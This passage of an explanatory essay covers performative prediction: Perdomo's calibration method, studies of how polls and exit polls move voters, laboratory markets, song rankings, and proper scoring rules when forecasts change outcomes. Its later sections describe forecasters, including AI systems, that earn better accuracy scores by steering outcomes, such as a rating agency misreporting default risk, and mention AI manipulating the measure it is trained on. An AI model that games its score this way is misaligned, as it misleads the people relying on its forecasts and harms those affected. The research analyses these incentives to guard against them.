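Whatever happens to the patient, A × c(x, p) × (y − p) can't then be positive. After a forecast of 1, for example, c × A is at least zero and y − p is at most zero. Now consider the square of the new total:

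(A + c(y − p))² = A² + 2Ac(y − p) + c²(y − p)²

The middle term is never positive and the last is never more than 1, so the square grows by at most 1 per patient. After n patients, the total is at most √n in size and the average is at most 1/√n. This limit on the average is 0.1 after 100 patients and 0.01 after 10,000. With several tests, the algorithm keeps a total for each test and applies the same rule to the sum of c × A over all the tests.

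The halving step works only if c(x, p) × A changes continuously with p, which the forecaster can ensure by choosing tests without jumps. Simon applied the same halving argument to the voters' reaction, which a pollster cannot control. Perdomo's method does not search for a fixed point of the reaction, so the reaction can have any number of jumps.

A weak set of tests leads to useless forecasts. If the only test always equals 1, K29 publishes 1 whenever the outcomes so far add up to at least as much as the forecasts, and 0 otherwise. If half the patients develop the disease, K29 gives about half of them a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, regardless of their age or smoking.

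The last step turns this procedure into a fixed rule for new patients. After n patients, the hospital has used n forecasting rules, one for each patient, because the rule changed as its records grew. From then on, it picks one of these rules at random for each new patient and publishes that rule's forecast. The hospital has already observed how one patient reacted to each rule's forecast, so its records are a fair sample of how the random mixture will perform.

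For k tests and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, Perdomo proves that the randomised forecast's error on every test is at most

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n)

With ten tests and 95 per cent confidence, this error is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 patients and 1.2 after a million. A hundred times as much data makes the error ten times smaller. No method can improve on this rate without further assumptions, because the same rate applies to estimating how often a biased coin lands heads.

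The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because each test averages over all patients. If a tenth of patients smoke, an error of 1.2 points on the test for smokers means their forecasts can be off by 12 points on average.

### A coin toss between two forecasts

Perdomo shows the limits of this guarantee with a simple example. An event has probability

R(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and R(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

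No single forecast is correct, because every forecast is off by one percentage point. But the forecaster can toss a fair coin to choose between publishing 50 per cent and 50.01 per cent. The event happens 51 per cent of the time after the lower forecast and 49.01 per cent of the time after the higher one. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.005 per cent.

The coin toss makes the errors cancel out without making either of them smaller. A reader who kept separate records for the two forecasts would notice that each is a point off. Tests without jumps can't detect these errors once the two forecasts are close enough together, because they treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

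The coin toss also makes the event about as hard to predict as possible, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. If the forecaster always published 0, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01. Always publishing 1 would give the same error, with the event happening 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are optimal by this measure, but if the event is a patient's death, the choice between them matters far more than their accuracy.

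A forecaster relying on past data would avoid both. While the forecaster tosses the coin, the event happens about half the time, so on those data a forecast of 0 would have a squared error of 0.5. Switching to 0 would appear to double the error but would actually cut it to a twenty-fifth of its current value. The coin toss is therefore performatively stable, even though it is nearly the worst of all possible forecasts. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts of yes-or-no events are stable if they pass a suitable set of tests.

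Farina and Perdomo extend the result on stability to cases where predictions also change people's features, and to the wide class of "no-regret" learning algorithms. In the long run, the average loss of such an algorithm is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. A random mixture of the models the algorithm has used is stable, however people react.

In one example, the outcome is 1 after any forecast up to one half and 0 after any higher forecast. If the forecaster always publishes the latest outcome, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the forecaster starts at 0 and then publishes the average of all outcomes so far, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. In this case the stable forecast is also the best one available, although it is still off by one half each time.

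Farina and Perdomo also let the reaction depend on every earlier forecast, as it does in a prestige loop. They then guarantee only that, over the forecasts already published, no single model would have had a smaller average loss on the outcomes that actually occurred. This doesn't show where the loop will lead, or whether people would have been better off with a less trusted forecaster.

### What remains of Morgenstern's argument

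Perdomo's hospital only keeps records of its forecasts and their outcomes. It never predicts how readers will react, which Morgenstern held a forecaster must do to be right. Its forecasts pass their tests even if readers try to make them fail, because K29's guarantee holds against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

But Morgenstern was arguing about whether an individual public forecast can be correct, and for some reactions none can. In the wheat market where all growers switch crops at $6, an economist who tossed a nearly fair coin to choose between forecasting $5.99 and $6 would be right on average but wrong by about $2 every year. Growers who noticed the pattern would also stop taking the forecasts at face value, which would change their reaction. Harel concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. Perdomo's result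 is compatible with that conclusion because Harel requires a single forecast to come true.

Morgenstern's objection that business cycles can't count as repeated trials also still applies, because Perdomo's method needs many trials under the same conditions. Even with a single test, the formula guarantees an error below 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence only after about 6,300 forecasts, though the actual error may be much smaller. A video platform can make that many predictions in moments, but an economist who made one forecast per business cycle would need more than 30,000 years if each cycle lasted five years.

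## How strongly people react to published forecasts

A pollster who forecasts one election every few years can't collect the thousands of results that Perdomo's method needs. To adjust a forecast for how voters will react to it, the pollster has to use other people's measurements. The most useful measurement is the slope of the reaction function, because it determines how large the adjustment should be. Most of the evidence comes from polls and elections, but much of it measures turnout or switching between candidates rather than the slope.

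### Polls about public policies

In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014), David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, they told each respondent that, according to an average of polls, a certain percentage of Americans supported each policy. The percentage was in fact a random figure between 20 and 80. The respondents then answered the original questions again.

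Raising the reported support for a policy from 20 to 80 per cent made people about 8 points more likely to support it, a slope of about 0.14. If voters reacted to election polls in the same way, a pollster who measured 52 per cent support in a race that everybody had assumed was even would have to publish 52.3 to be correct. Publishing 52 would be off by 0.3 points, about a tenth of the margin of error of a survey of a thousand people.

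The slope was about 0.23 for free trade, 0.10 for Afghanistan and 0.06 for public financing, and only the slope for free trade was statistically distinguishable from zero. Republicans and Democrats were not divided over free trade, and many respondents had no firm view of it. Across all three policies, the estimates imply a slope of about 0.3 for someone undecided beforehand and about zero for someone certain how they would vote. Only about 18 people per policy saw each of the 13 possible figures, so the experiment provides little evidence about jumps.

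Rothschild and Malhotra did not include a comparison group that saw no poll. LSE EUROPP, a blog on European politics, describes an experiment that did, on topics including vaccination and refugees. People who saw what others thought gave much the same answers as people who didn't. But those who changed their estimate of majority opinion after seeing the vaccination poll also tended to move towards the majority. These results are compatible with Rothschild and Malhotra's if most people already had a fair idea of what others thought, because random figures would then surprise them more than real ones and have a larger effect.

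Voters also react to the direction a poll is moving. In a Danish survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found a bandwagon effect that was strongest when a party was gaining. Barnfield ran six experiments in Britain with more than 14,000 people in total. Respondents expected a party to do better if they saw that its support had risen to a given level than if they saw that level without any sign of growth, even when the rise was well within the margin of error. A pollster who publishes 40 per cent may therefore need different reaction functions for a party that was at 36 last month and a party that was at 40 all along.

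### Chances of winning

Many election forecasters now publish a candidate's chance of winning as well as, or instead of, an expected share of the vote. The two numbers can give very different impressions of the same lead. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Under their assumptions about polling error, an expected vote share of 55 per cent was equivalent to an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while people who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent. Some participants had confused the two numbers.

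To test whether election forecasts affect turnout, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game for five rounds. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw an expected vote share and a chance of winning, which supposedly came from a poll of the players but were random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance shown was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away.

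Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the expected vote share, but this is weak evidence that vote shares don't matter. The estimated effect was 0.13 points per percentage point of vote share, nearly as large as the 0.17 per percentage point of the chance of winning. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero because the vote shares were all within 10 points of 50. It still matters which of the two numbers a forecaster publishes, because a modest lead in votes usually corresponds to a large lead in the chance of winning.

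The game also suggests that reactions can be gradual even when strict self-interest would make them abrupt. Voting cost $1 and winning paid $4 more than losing, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if that vote had more than a one in four chance of deciding the round. If everybody had calculated like this, voting would have collapsed as soon as the forecast moved slightly away from even, but it declined gradually.

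Lower turnout changes who wins only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between the leading and trailing teams. They nevertheless suspect that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the audience for forecasting websites leaned left and an unusually large share of Democrats expected an easy win. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.8, so a small difference in turnout could have changed the result in those states. In surveys since 1952, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5 per cent less likely to vote. That is a correlation, and such people may differ from other voters in ways the surveys didn't record.

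### Voters who already knew the results

Natural experiments avoid the artificial settings of games and surveys. Until 2005, French citizens in Polynesia, the Caribbean and other territories west of the mainland could vote in presidential elections after television channels had announced the result. A reform then moved their vote to Saturday, a day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with French territories further east, which had always voted before the announcement. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, turnout rose from 46 to 65 per cent in the west and from 55 to 64 per cent in the east.

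Morton and colleagues estimate from this comparison that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Other versions of the calculation gave estimates of 6 to 18 points. They found no significant effect in parliamentary elections, where mainland results don't decide who wins the local seat. This supports the idea that people stayed at home because the presidential race was over.

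Their evidence for a bandwagon effect is weaker. Before the reform, a larger lead on the mainland went with a larger lead for the same candidate in the western territories, and afterwards the relation reversed. But the data include only four rounds of voting after the reform. The estimate for that period implies that each extra point of lead on the mainland cut the candidate's lead in the west by four points, which is hard to believe as a lasting feature of French politics. The data also cannot distinguish people who switched to the winner from supporters of the loser who stayed at home.

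A later French study suggests the opposite. During the second round of the 2017 presidential election, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations had closed. In *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections*, Grillo and Raiber (2024) estimate that this lowered turnout by 1.1 points, with a stronger effect near the Belgian border. An earlier version of the paper estimated a drop of 3 to 4 points. Grillo and Raiber also found suggestive evidence of a small underdog effect, which may have cut the winner's margin by up to a point. Turnout probably fell less than it did overseas because many people had already voted when the polls came out, and others never saw them.

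British general elections before 1918 took place over a fortnight or more, so people in late constituencies could read the early results in the newspapers. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* analyses eight of these elections, using changes in when constituencies voted. A constituency that voted on the first day of one election and the eighth day of the next swung an extra 1.65 points to the national winner. A swing of that size could overturn a majority below 3.3 points, and almost a tenth of seats had majorities that small.

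The British bandwagon peaked around the eighth day and had faded by about the fifteenth. This was partly because the effect was weaker far from London, where many of the late constituencies were. The bandwagon still faded after adjusting for distance, so voters also seem to have become less impressed by the early results. In the article's possible explanation, voters who know little about the parties first take a lead as a sign that better-informed people think the leading party competent. If many voters then switch to it, later voters can infer that most people were as poorly informed as they were, and they discount the lead.

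The pattern is clearer in the eight elections together than in any one. Part of the swing may have another cause, because a party with a more persuasive message could win the election and gain support during the fortnight even if nobody followed the early results.

The newest natural experiment shows a much larger reaction. On 12 April 2026, during the first round of Peru's presidential election, voting materials failed to arrive at 13 polling places in Lima, so about 55,000 registered voters had to vote the next day. By then, two firms had published exit polls that both put Keiko Fujimori first but disagreed about who was second. Five candidates were close enough to compete for the two places in the runoff. In *Information and voting*, Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026) compared the delayed polling places with 39 similar ones where people had voted on time.

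| Candidate | Exit polls (per cent of votes) | Estimated change at delayed polling places (points of the registered electorate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fujimori | 16.5 and 16.6 | +0.8 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| López Aliaga | 12.8 and 11.0 | +3.9 |
| Nieto | 11.6 and 10.7 | +11.2 |
| Belmont | 10.5 and 11.8 | −2.8 |
| Sánchez | 10.0 and 12.1 | +1.2 |
| López Chau | 8.6 and 7.1 | −2.9 |
| Álvarez | 7.1 and 7.0 | −4.4 |

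The remaining candidates together lost another 9.9 points. This looks like tactical voting, in which supporters of candidates with no chance switch to an acceptable candidate who might reach the runoff. Tactical voting doesn't explain why Nieto, whom neither firm had placed second, gained so much more than the others. Sánchez reached the runoff. Belmont's loss may be due to news about his health rather than the exit polls.

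Gallardo and colleagues can't separate the effect of the exit polls from everything else that changed overnight. Partial official results were also available, Monday was a working day, and the authorities had announced that affected voters might not have to pay the usual fine for not voting. But turnout alone can't easily explain a gain of 11 points for one candidate. If the whole country had been able to react this way to a forecast published the day before, a forecast based on Sunday's voting intentions could have been badly wrong.

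### Why bandwagon and underdog findings conflict

Reviews of this research do not settle the sign of the slope. *How election polls shape voting behaviour* (Dahlgaard et al.) cites recent bandwagon findings from the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany. Lammers and colleagues cite strong natural experiments in both directions. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some voters until after the first results were out, and those voters moved towards the leading candidate. In India, a ban on publishing polling information took effect at different times in different states, and trailing parties did better where the information was still available.

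The findings conflict partly because most studies measure only the net change in votes. If a poll makes 3 per cent of voters switch to the leading party and another 3 per cent switch away from it, the shifts cancel out and the measured slope is zero. Lammers and colleagues therefore followed 1,007 individual voters through Poland's 2019 parliamentary election. People who knew less about politics were more likely to switch from a trailing party to a leading one, and people who cared more about equality were more likely to switch the other way. In two experiments with simulated elections, they changed how much participants knew and how much they thought about fairness, and found effects in the same directions. The mix of voters differs between countries and between elections, so the sign of the slope could differ too.

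This cancellation helps a pollster who wants to get the total right, but it helps less if the mix of reactions shifts. For example, a scandal that makes the leading party look like a bully could create a net underdog effect where there had been no net effect, even if the polls stayed the same.

The rules of the election also matter. In the first round in Peru, Fujimori's supporters had little reason to react because her place in the runoff looked safe, and the large shifts in support were among the candidates behind her. A researcher who had tested only whether the leader gained would have found no effect. In a runoff between two candidates, nobody needs to abandon a preferred candidate who has no chance in order to influence who qualifies. Voters may still want to back the winner or help the loser, and the forecast may also affect turnout. Supporters of the loser may give up, which increases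 the winner's margin, or supporters of the winner may feel safe enough to stay at home, which reduces it.

Timing also explains some of the conflict between results. In the British elections, the bandwagon grew in the first week and shrank in the second, so a study's result would have depended on which week it covered.

### Prices that depend on forecasts

On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives, a figure it soon corrected. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50 per cent, and that yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Little else was happening at the time, so traders were probably reacting to the forecast. Their trades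 could not change how people had voted.

Laboratory markets make it possible to watch prices and forecasts interact for much longer. Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and two co-authors (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, had groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and paid them for accuracy. The price in each round depended on the average of the six forecasts, A, plus a small random amount. Participants did not know the formula, which was one of these two:

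negative feedback: price = (20/21)(123 − A)

positive feedback: price = (20/21)(A + 3)

Both formulas have their fixed point at 60. Their slopes are about −0.95 and +0.95, so prices react equally strongly to forecasts in the two markets, but in opposite directions. With negative feedback, prices settled close to 60 within a few rounds. With positive feedback, participants soon agreed with one another, but on a price other than 60, and the market price swung slowly above and below 60.

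A theory based only on the size of the slope would not predict this difference. If everybody simply forecast the previous price, both markets would take about 14 rounds to halve their distance from 60. But people in the two markets see errors of very different sizes. If the average forecast is 80, the price is about 41 with negative feedback and about 79 with positive feedback. The first group can see that it was badly wrong, while the second was off by only about one and has little reason to suspect that the fixed point is 20 below its forecast.

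Cautious corrections also help only one of the groups. If everybody moves halfway from their last forecast to the last price, forecasts get about 98 per cent closer to 60 in a single round with negative feedback, but only about 2 per cent closer with positive feedback. Finding the correct forecast by trial and error should therefore be easier in a wheat market than in a strong bandwagon, even if both have slopes between −1 and 1.

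Heemeijer, Hommes and their co-authors chose the slopes themselves, so their experiment measures how people learn in a market with a given reaction, not how strongly growers or investors react outside the laboratory. The experiment also had no public forecaster for everyone to follow. With positive feedback, a trusted forecaster could have brought the price to 60 at once by announcing 60, or kept it near 80 by repeatedly announcing 80, with errors of about one.

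### Rankings of songs

A list of popular songs reports past choices, but listeners can treat it as a forecast of what they will like. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested what happens when such a list is false. They set up a website where 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Once the site had real download counts, they inverted them for some later visitors, so the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, the second most popular appeared to be the second least, and so on. Other visitors still saw the true counts.

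For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, because visitors downloaded songs more when false counts made them look popular and less when false counts made them look unpopular. But the best songs recovered their popularity in the long run, so the inverted ranking as a whole was not self-fulfilling. Visitors who saw false counts also downloaded fewer songs in total, perhaps because the list often led them to songs they didn't enjoy.

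Each song therefore had its own reaction function. Whether visitors chose a song of middling appeal depended heavily on its apparent rank, while a very good song did well with anyone who played it. Similarly, polls in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment had the most influence on people with the weakest views of their own.

### Epidemics and school dropouts

Public agencies often publish forecasts hoping to make them false. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases of Ebola by the following January, or 1.4 million including unreported cases, if nobody took further measures or changed their behaviour. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases.

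The gap between the estimate and the actual number of cases doesn't measure the effect of the forecast. The United States had announced a military aid mission a week before the estimate came out. People in the affected countries could see the disease spreading without reading any forecast, and they changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The estimate may also have been too high for reasons unrelated to anyone's reaction. It was explicitly a forecast of what would happen without further action, so the low number of cases didn't prove it wrong. Epidemic forecasts probably do have falling reaction functions, since frightened people take precautions, but a case like this one can't be used to estimate the slope.

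Schools provide better data because they make forecasts about thousands of people. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating on time, so that schools can help them. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and three co-authors evaluated the system using nearly a decade of records. They compared pupils whose scores were just high enough for a warning label with pupils whose scores fell just short. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so a difference in their graduation rates would show the label's effect.

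The predictions ranked pupils accurately by risk. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but Perdomo and his co-authors couldn't rule out that they had no effect. The reaction function was therefore nearly flat, which a pollster would welcome. But this system was meant to change the outcome, and its accuracy partly reflects how little changed, as with some medical models. The comparison applies only to pupils near the threshold, so it doesn't show whether schools helped those at much higher risk.

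### The missing outcome without a forecast

Hardly any of these studies can show whether a forecast was self-fulfilling or self-defeating, because they didn't observe what would have happened without one. All of Rothschild and Malhotra's respondents saw a poll, and every player in the voting game saw a forecast. French voters overseas had read ordinary opinion polls for months before the Saturday vote. The Peruvians who voted on time had also seen polls, up to a week before the election. Each study compares the effects of one set of published information with those of another. It is difficult to do otherwise outside a laboratory, because a country without any forecasts is hard to find.

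A forecaster who only wants to be right doesn't need to know what would have happened without a published forecast. In the bandwagon election used to illustrate Simon's proof, the slope was 0.6. A pollster who published 52 per cent and saw the candidate get 53.2 could use that result and the slope to calculate that the correct forecast was 55. Critics who want to know whether the poll helped the candidate do need to know what the result would have been without it, and they can't calculate that from the slope unless they also know what voters expected beforehand.

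The slope measured in an experiment may not hold in an election. Rothschild and Malhotra's participants each reacted to a poll alone and within minutes. When a newspaper publishes a poll, donors, campaign staff and other journalists react too, and voters hear about it from one another for weeks. These reactions could make the slope steeper than 0.14, but voters in a real campaign also see several conflicting polls and a great deal of other news, which could make it flatter. If the true slope were 0.6, a pollster who used 0.14 would publish 52.3 instead of 55, and the candidate would get 53.4.

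## What a forecaster paid for accuracy has reason to say

A forecaster who is paid only for accuracy may still earn more by publishing a wrong forecast than by publishing a correct one.

### How a score rewards honesty

Suppose a weather service pays a forecaster according to the quadratic score, which statisticians also call the Brier score. The forecaster publishes a probability p that it will rain tomorrow. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

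−(p − y)²

so a perfect forecast gets 0, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong gets −1.

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent can expect a score of −0.21 from publishing 70. Publishing 90 lowers the expected score to −0.25, and so does publishing 50. In general, if the true chance of rain is q, the expected score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for publishing anything other than q. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is, and ranges from −0.25 for a coin toss to zero for a certainty. Since the forecaster can't change the weather, publishing q gives the highest expected score.

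A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect no higher score than the one they get by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a lower score from any other report. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and AI developers use it to train large language models.

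These guarantees assume that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it in 1956.

### Making the event easier to predict

If the forecast does affect the event, the chance q becomes R(p), and the expected score is

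−(p − R(p))² − R(p)(1 − R(p))

The forecaster can now raise the score either by bringing the forecast closer to the outcome or by making the outcome less uncertain.

In lending, for example, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that a high predicted risk of default can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose a rating agency publishes p as a borrower's risk of default, and the actual risk is then R(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p. The only correct public forecast is 20 per cent.

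| Published risk | Actual risk | Penalty for the error | Penalty for the uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | −0.1500 |
| 5% | 16.25% | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | −0.1488 |
| 10% | 17.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1444 | −0.1500 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.1600 | −0.1600 |
| 30% | 22.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1744 | −0.1800 |

The agency does best by publishing 5 per cent, although the actual risk is then more than three times as high. Lenders who believe the rating will charge too little.

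If the agency publishes 19 per cent instead of the correct 20, the actual risk falls by a quarter of a point. The forecast is then off by three quarters of a point, which adds only 0.00006 to the penalty because the score squares the error. The lower risk reduces the penalty for uncertainty by 0.0015, about 27 times as much. The agency can therefore improve its score by publishing less than the correct forecast, and by going lower until the error penalty grows as fast as the uncertainty penalty shrinks.

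For a weak borrower whose only correct forecast is 80 per cent, the agency scores best at the same reaction strength by reporting 95 per cent, which raises the actual risk to 83.75 per cent. The score rewards the agency for helping strong borrowers and harming weak ones, because both changes make defaults easier to predict. If a higher forecast lowers the risk instead of raising it, the agency can push the actual risk further from 50 per cent by publishing a figure closer to 50 per cent than the correct one.

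In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson proved that the problem arises for every strictly proper rule, not just the quadratic score. For any such rule and any forecast short of certainty, there is a reaction that makes that forecast the only correct one, yet another report scores better. Their proof starts from a reaction that makes every forecast correct, so a forecaster can score almost perfectly by announcing a near-certainty. Changing that reaction slightly leaves only one correct forecast but hardly changes the scores, so a near-certainty still scores better.

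For example, if R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the only correct forecast is 50 per cent, with an expected quadratic score of −0.25. If the forecaster publishes 100 per cent, the event happens 90 per cent of the time and the expected score is −0.10.

A second theorem covers typical cases. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under fairly mild assumptions about the draw, there is zero probability that the best-scoring report is both correct and less than certain. For that, the gain from a small misreport would have to happen to be exactly zero at the fixed point.

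The incentive can also be dangerous where no correct forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. The forecaster scores best by predicting exactly 70 per cent, which is 20 points too low but as close to 90 as possible without triggering the extra care. These patients therefore don't receive it.

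### How large the error can be

For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error of the best-scoring report is at most the steepest slope of the reaction multiplied by the report's distance from 50 per cent. The rating agency's slope is 0.25 and its report is 45 points from 50, so the limit is 11.25 points, which equals its actual error. Since no report can be more than 50 points from the middle, the error cannot exceed half the slope. If probabilities reacted only as strongly as voters did in Rothschild and Malhotra's poll experiment, where the slope was 0.14, the error would be at most 7 points.

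In simulations with straight-line reactions, the largest errors matched this limit for slopes up to 0.5, reaching 25 points at 0.5. With steeper slopes, the largest errors were smaller, because the outcome follows the forecast closely and the forecaster can't publish more than 100 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated straight-line reactions. They measured inaccuracy as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. The average was 0.10, about what a forecaster would get by overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. A quarter of the reports had an inaccuracy above 0.138. Errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common, although real readers may not react like the simulated ones.

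For a yes-or-no event, an employer who knows the maximum slope can make the error as small as desired by choosing a different proper scoring rule. The penalty for misreporting has to be large relative to the reward for more extreme outcomes, and an exponential formula can achieve this at every probability. But the stakes then differ enormously between forecasts. To keep the rating agency within one point of the actual risk, such a formula would penalise the same small misreport about 65 times as heavily at 67 per cent as at 50, and nearly six billion times as heavily at 95 per cent as at 5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small guaranteed error is imbalanced in this way. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high.

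With three or more outcomes, any given strength of reaction allows an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, even an impractical one. When reactions are weak, this error grows at least in proportion to their strength. A pollster who forecasts three candidates' chances of winning can therefore have a reason to misreport under any proper scoring rule.

A small error also does not make the forecaster neutral between several correct forecasts. In the example of the newspaper's AI system and the bank run, an exponential scoring rule that rewards high probabilities more would favour forecasting a 90 per cent chance of a run over a 10 per cent chance, though both forecasts would be equally correct.

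### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A forecaster's employer wants knowledge of the world and uses the accuracy score to measure it. This works for weather forecasters, who can raise their scores only by learning more about the weather, but a rating agency can also raise its score by changing the risk it rates.

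Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects. Suppose the agency switches from publishing 20 per cent to publishing 5. If the actual risk stayed at 20 per cent, the agency's expected score would fall by 0.0225. But the actual risk also drops, which adds 0.0338, so the agency gains about 0.011 overall without knowing any more about the borrower.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from the goal:

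- **Regressional:** choosing whatever measures highest also selects for errors in the measurement.
- **Extremal:** very high values occur only in unusual conditions, where the old link between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** acting on the measure changes the link. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may find that the windmills themselves slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with other goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

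The rating agency fits the cobra story well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of that story, people raise the measure by changing something the reward's designer assumed was fixed. The employer who chose the quadratic score assumed the borrower's risk was fixed, and the agency changed it.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* argues that performative prediction covers more than Goodhart's law, because forecasts can change the world without anyone manipulating a measure. Drivers who crowd onto a recommended route, for example, are only trying to get home. The agency's misreport is still a case of Goodhart's law, since the agency gains by exploiting its score.

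A better argument for a fifth category comes from forecasters who choose between several correct forecasts. The newspaper that causes a bank run by announcing a 90 per cent chance of one has made an accurate forecast. The score still measures accuracy as well as before, but the employer was wrong to assume that an accurate forecaster only reports on the world. But Manheim and Garrabrant define this kind of failure as a breakdown in the relationship between the measure and the goal, whatever the goal is, so their definition can cover this case too.

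The label "adversarial" fits less well than "causal". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it only for an AI system that actively manipulates the measure used to train it. But a program that tried reports at random and kept those that scored best would also end up publishing 5 per cent, without planning to manipulate anyone. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and suggests more tentatively that defining it by agents rather than statistics may have drawbacks.

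The classification matters mainly for choosing a remedy. More data would reduce measurement error, but it wouldn't help here because the agency already knows the reaction perfectly. The employer has to change either what the agency earns or how its forecast can affect the outcome.

### A salary and an audit

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers an employer who can audit the forecaster, for example by demanding the documents behind a forecast. The audit is more likely to expose a misreport and lead to a fine when the published probability is further from the one the forecaster would have given if the forecast had no influence.

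Adding audits to a proper scoring rule reduces a forecaster's incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. If the expected fine equals the squared distance from the agency's correct forecast of 20 per cent, the agency publishes 15 per cent instead of 5. If the fine is seven times as large, the agency publishes 19 per cent. Chan proves that no fine makes the honest report optimal under a strictly proper rule, except where the true probability is 50 per cent or the outcome is certain.

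Chan's solution is to stop paying for accuracy. If the forecaster gets a fixed salary and otherwise risks only a fine, the honest report is always best for the forecaster. But an auditor needs some independent idea of the true probability, since a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. The rule also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about the event. Chan doesn't see how an employer could impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

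Chan's rule may also reward a forecaster for publishing the private forecast rather than one that would be correct once public. In one of Chan's models, a very confident forecast moves the probability back towards 50 per cent, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. If a candidate would have had an 80 per cent chance without a public forecast, the rule rewards the forecaster for publishing 80 per cent, although the candidate's chance then drops to about 69 per cent.

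### Conditional forecasts

An employer can also ask for a forecast of what will happen under each possible response. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example structured like a Covid forecast. Suppose the chance of a large outbreak is 80 per cent without a lockdown and 25 per cent with one, and the government imposes a lockdown if the published chance is above 50 per cent. No single forecast is correct, because publishing a figure above 50 per cent lowers the chance to 25 per cent, and publishing any other figure leaves it at 80. But the forecaster can publish both conditional figures, which will be correct whatever the government decides. Similarly, climate scientists forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions.

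Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which factors can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response it is conditional on. In the Covid example, the guarantee fails if the figure of 80 per cent also frightens people into staying at home when there is no lockdown. The forecaster would then have to make the forecast conditional on how many people stay at home as well. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

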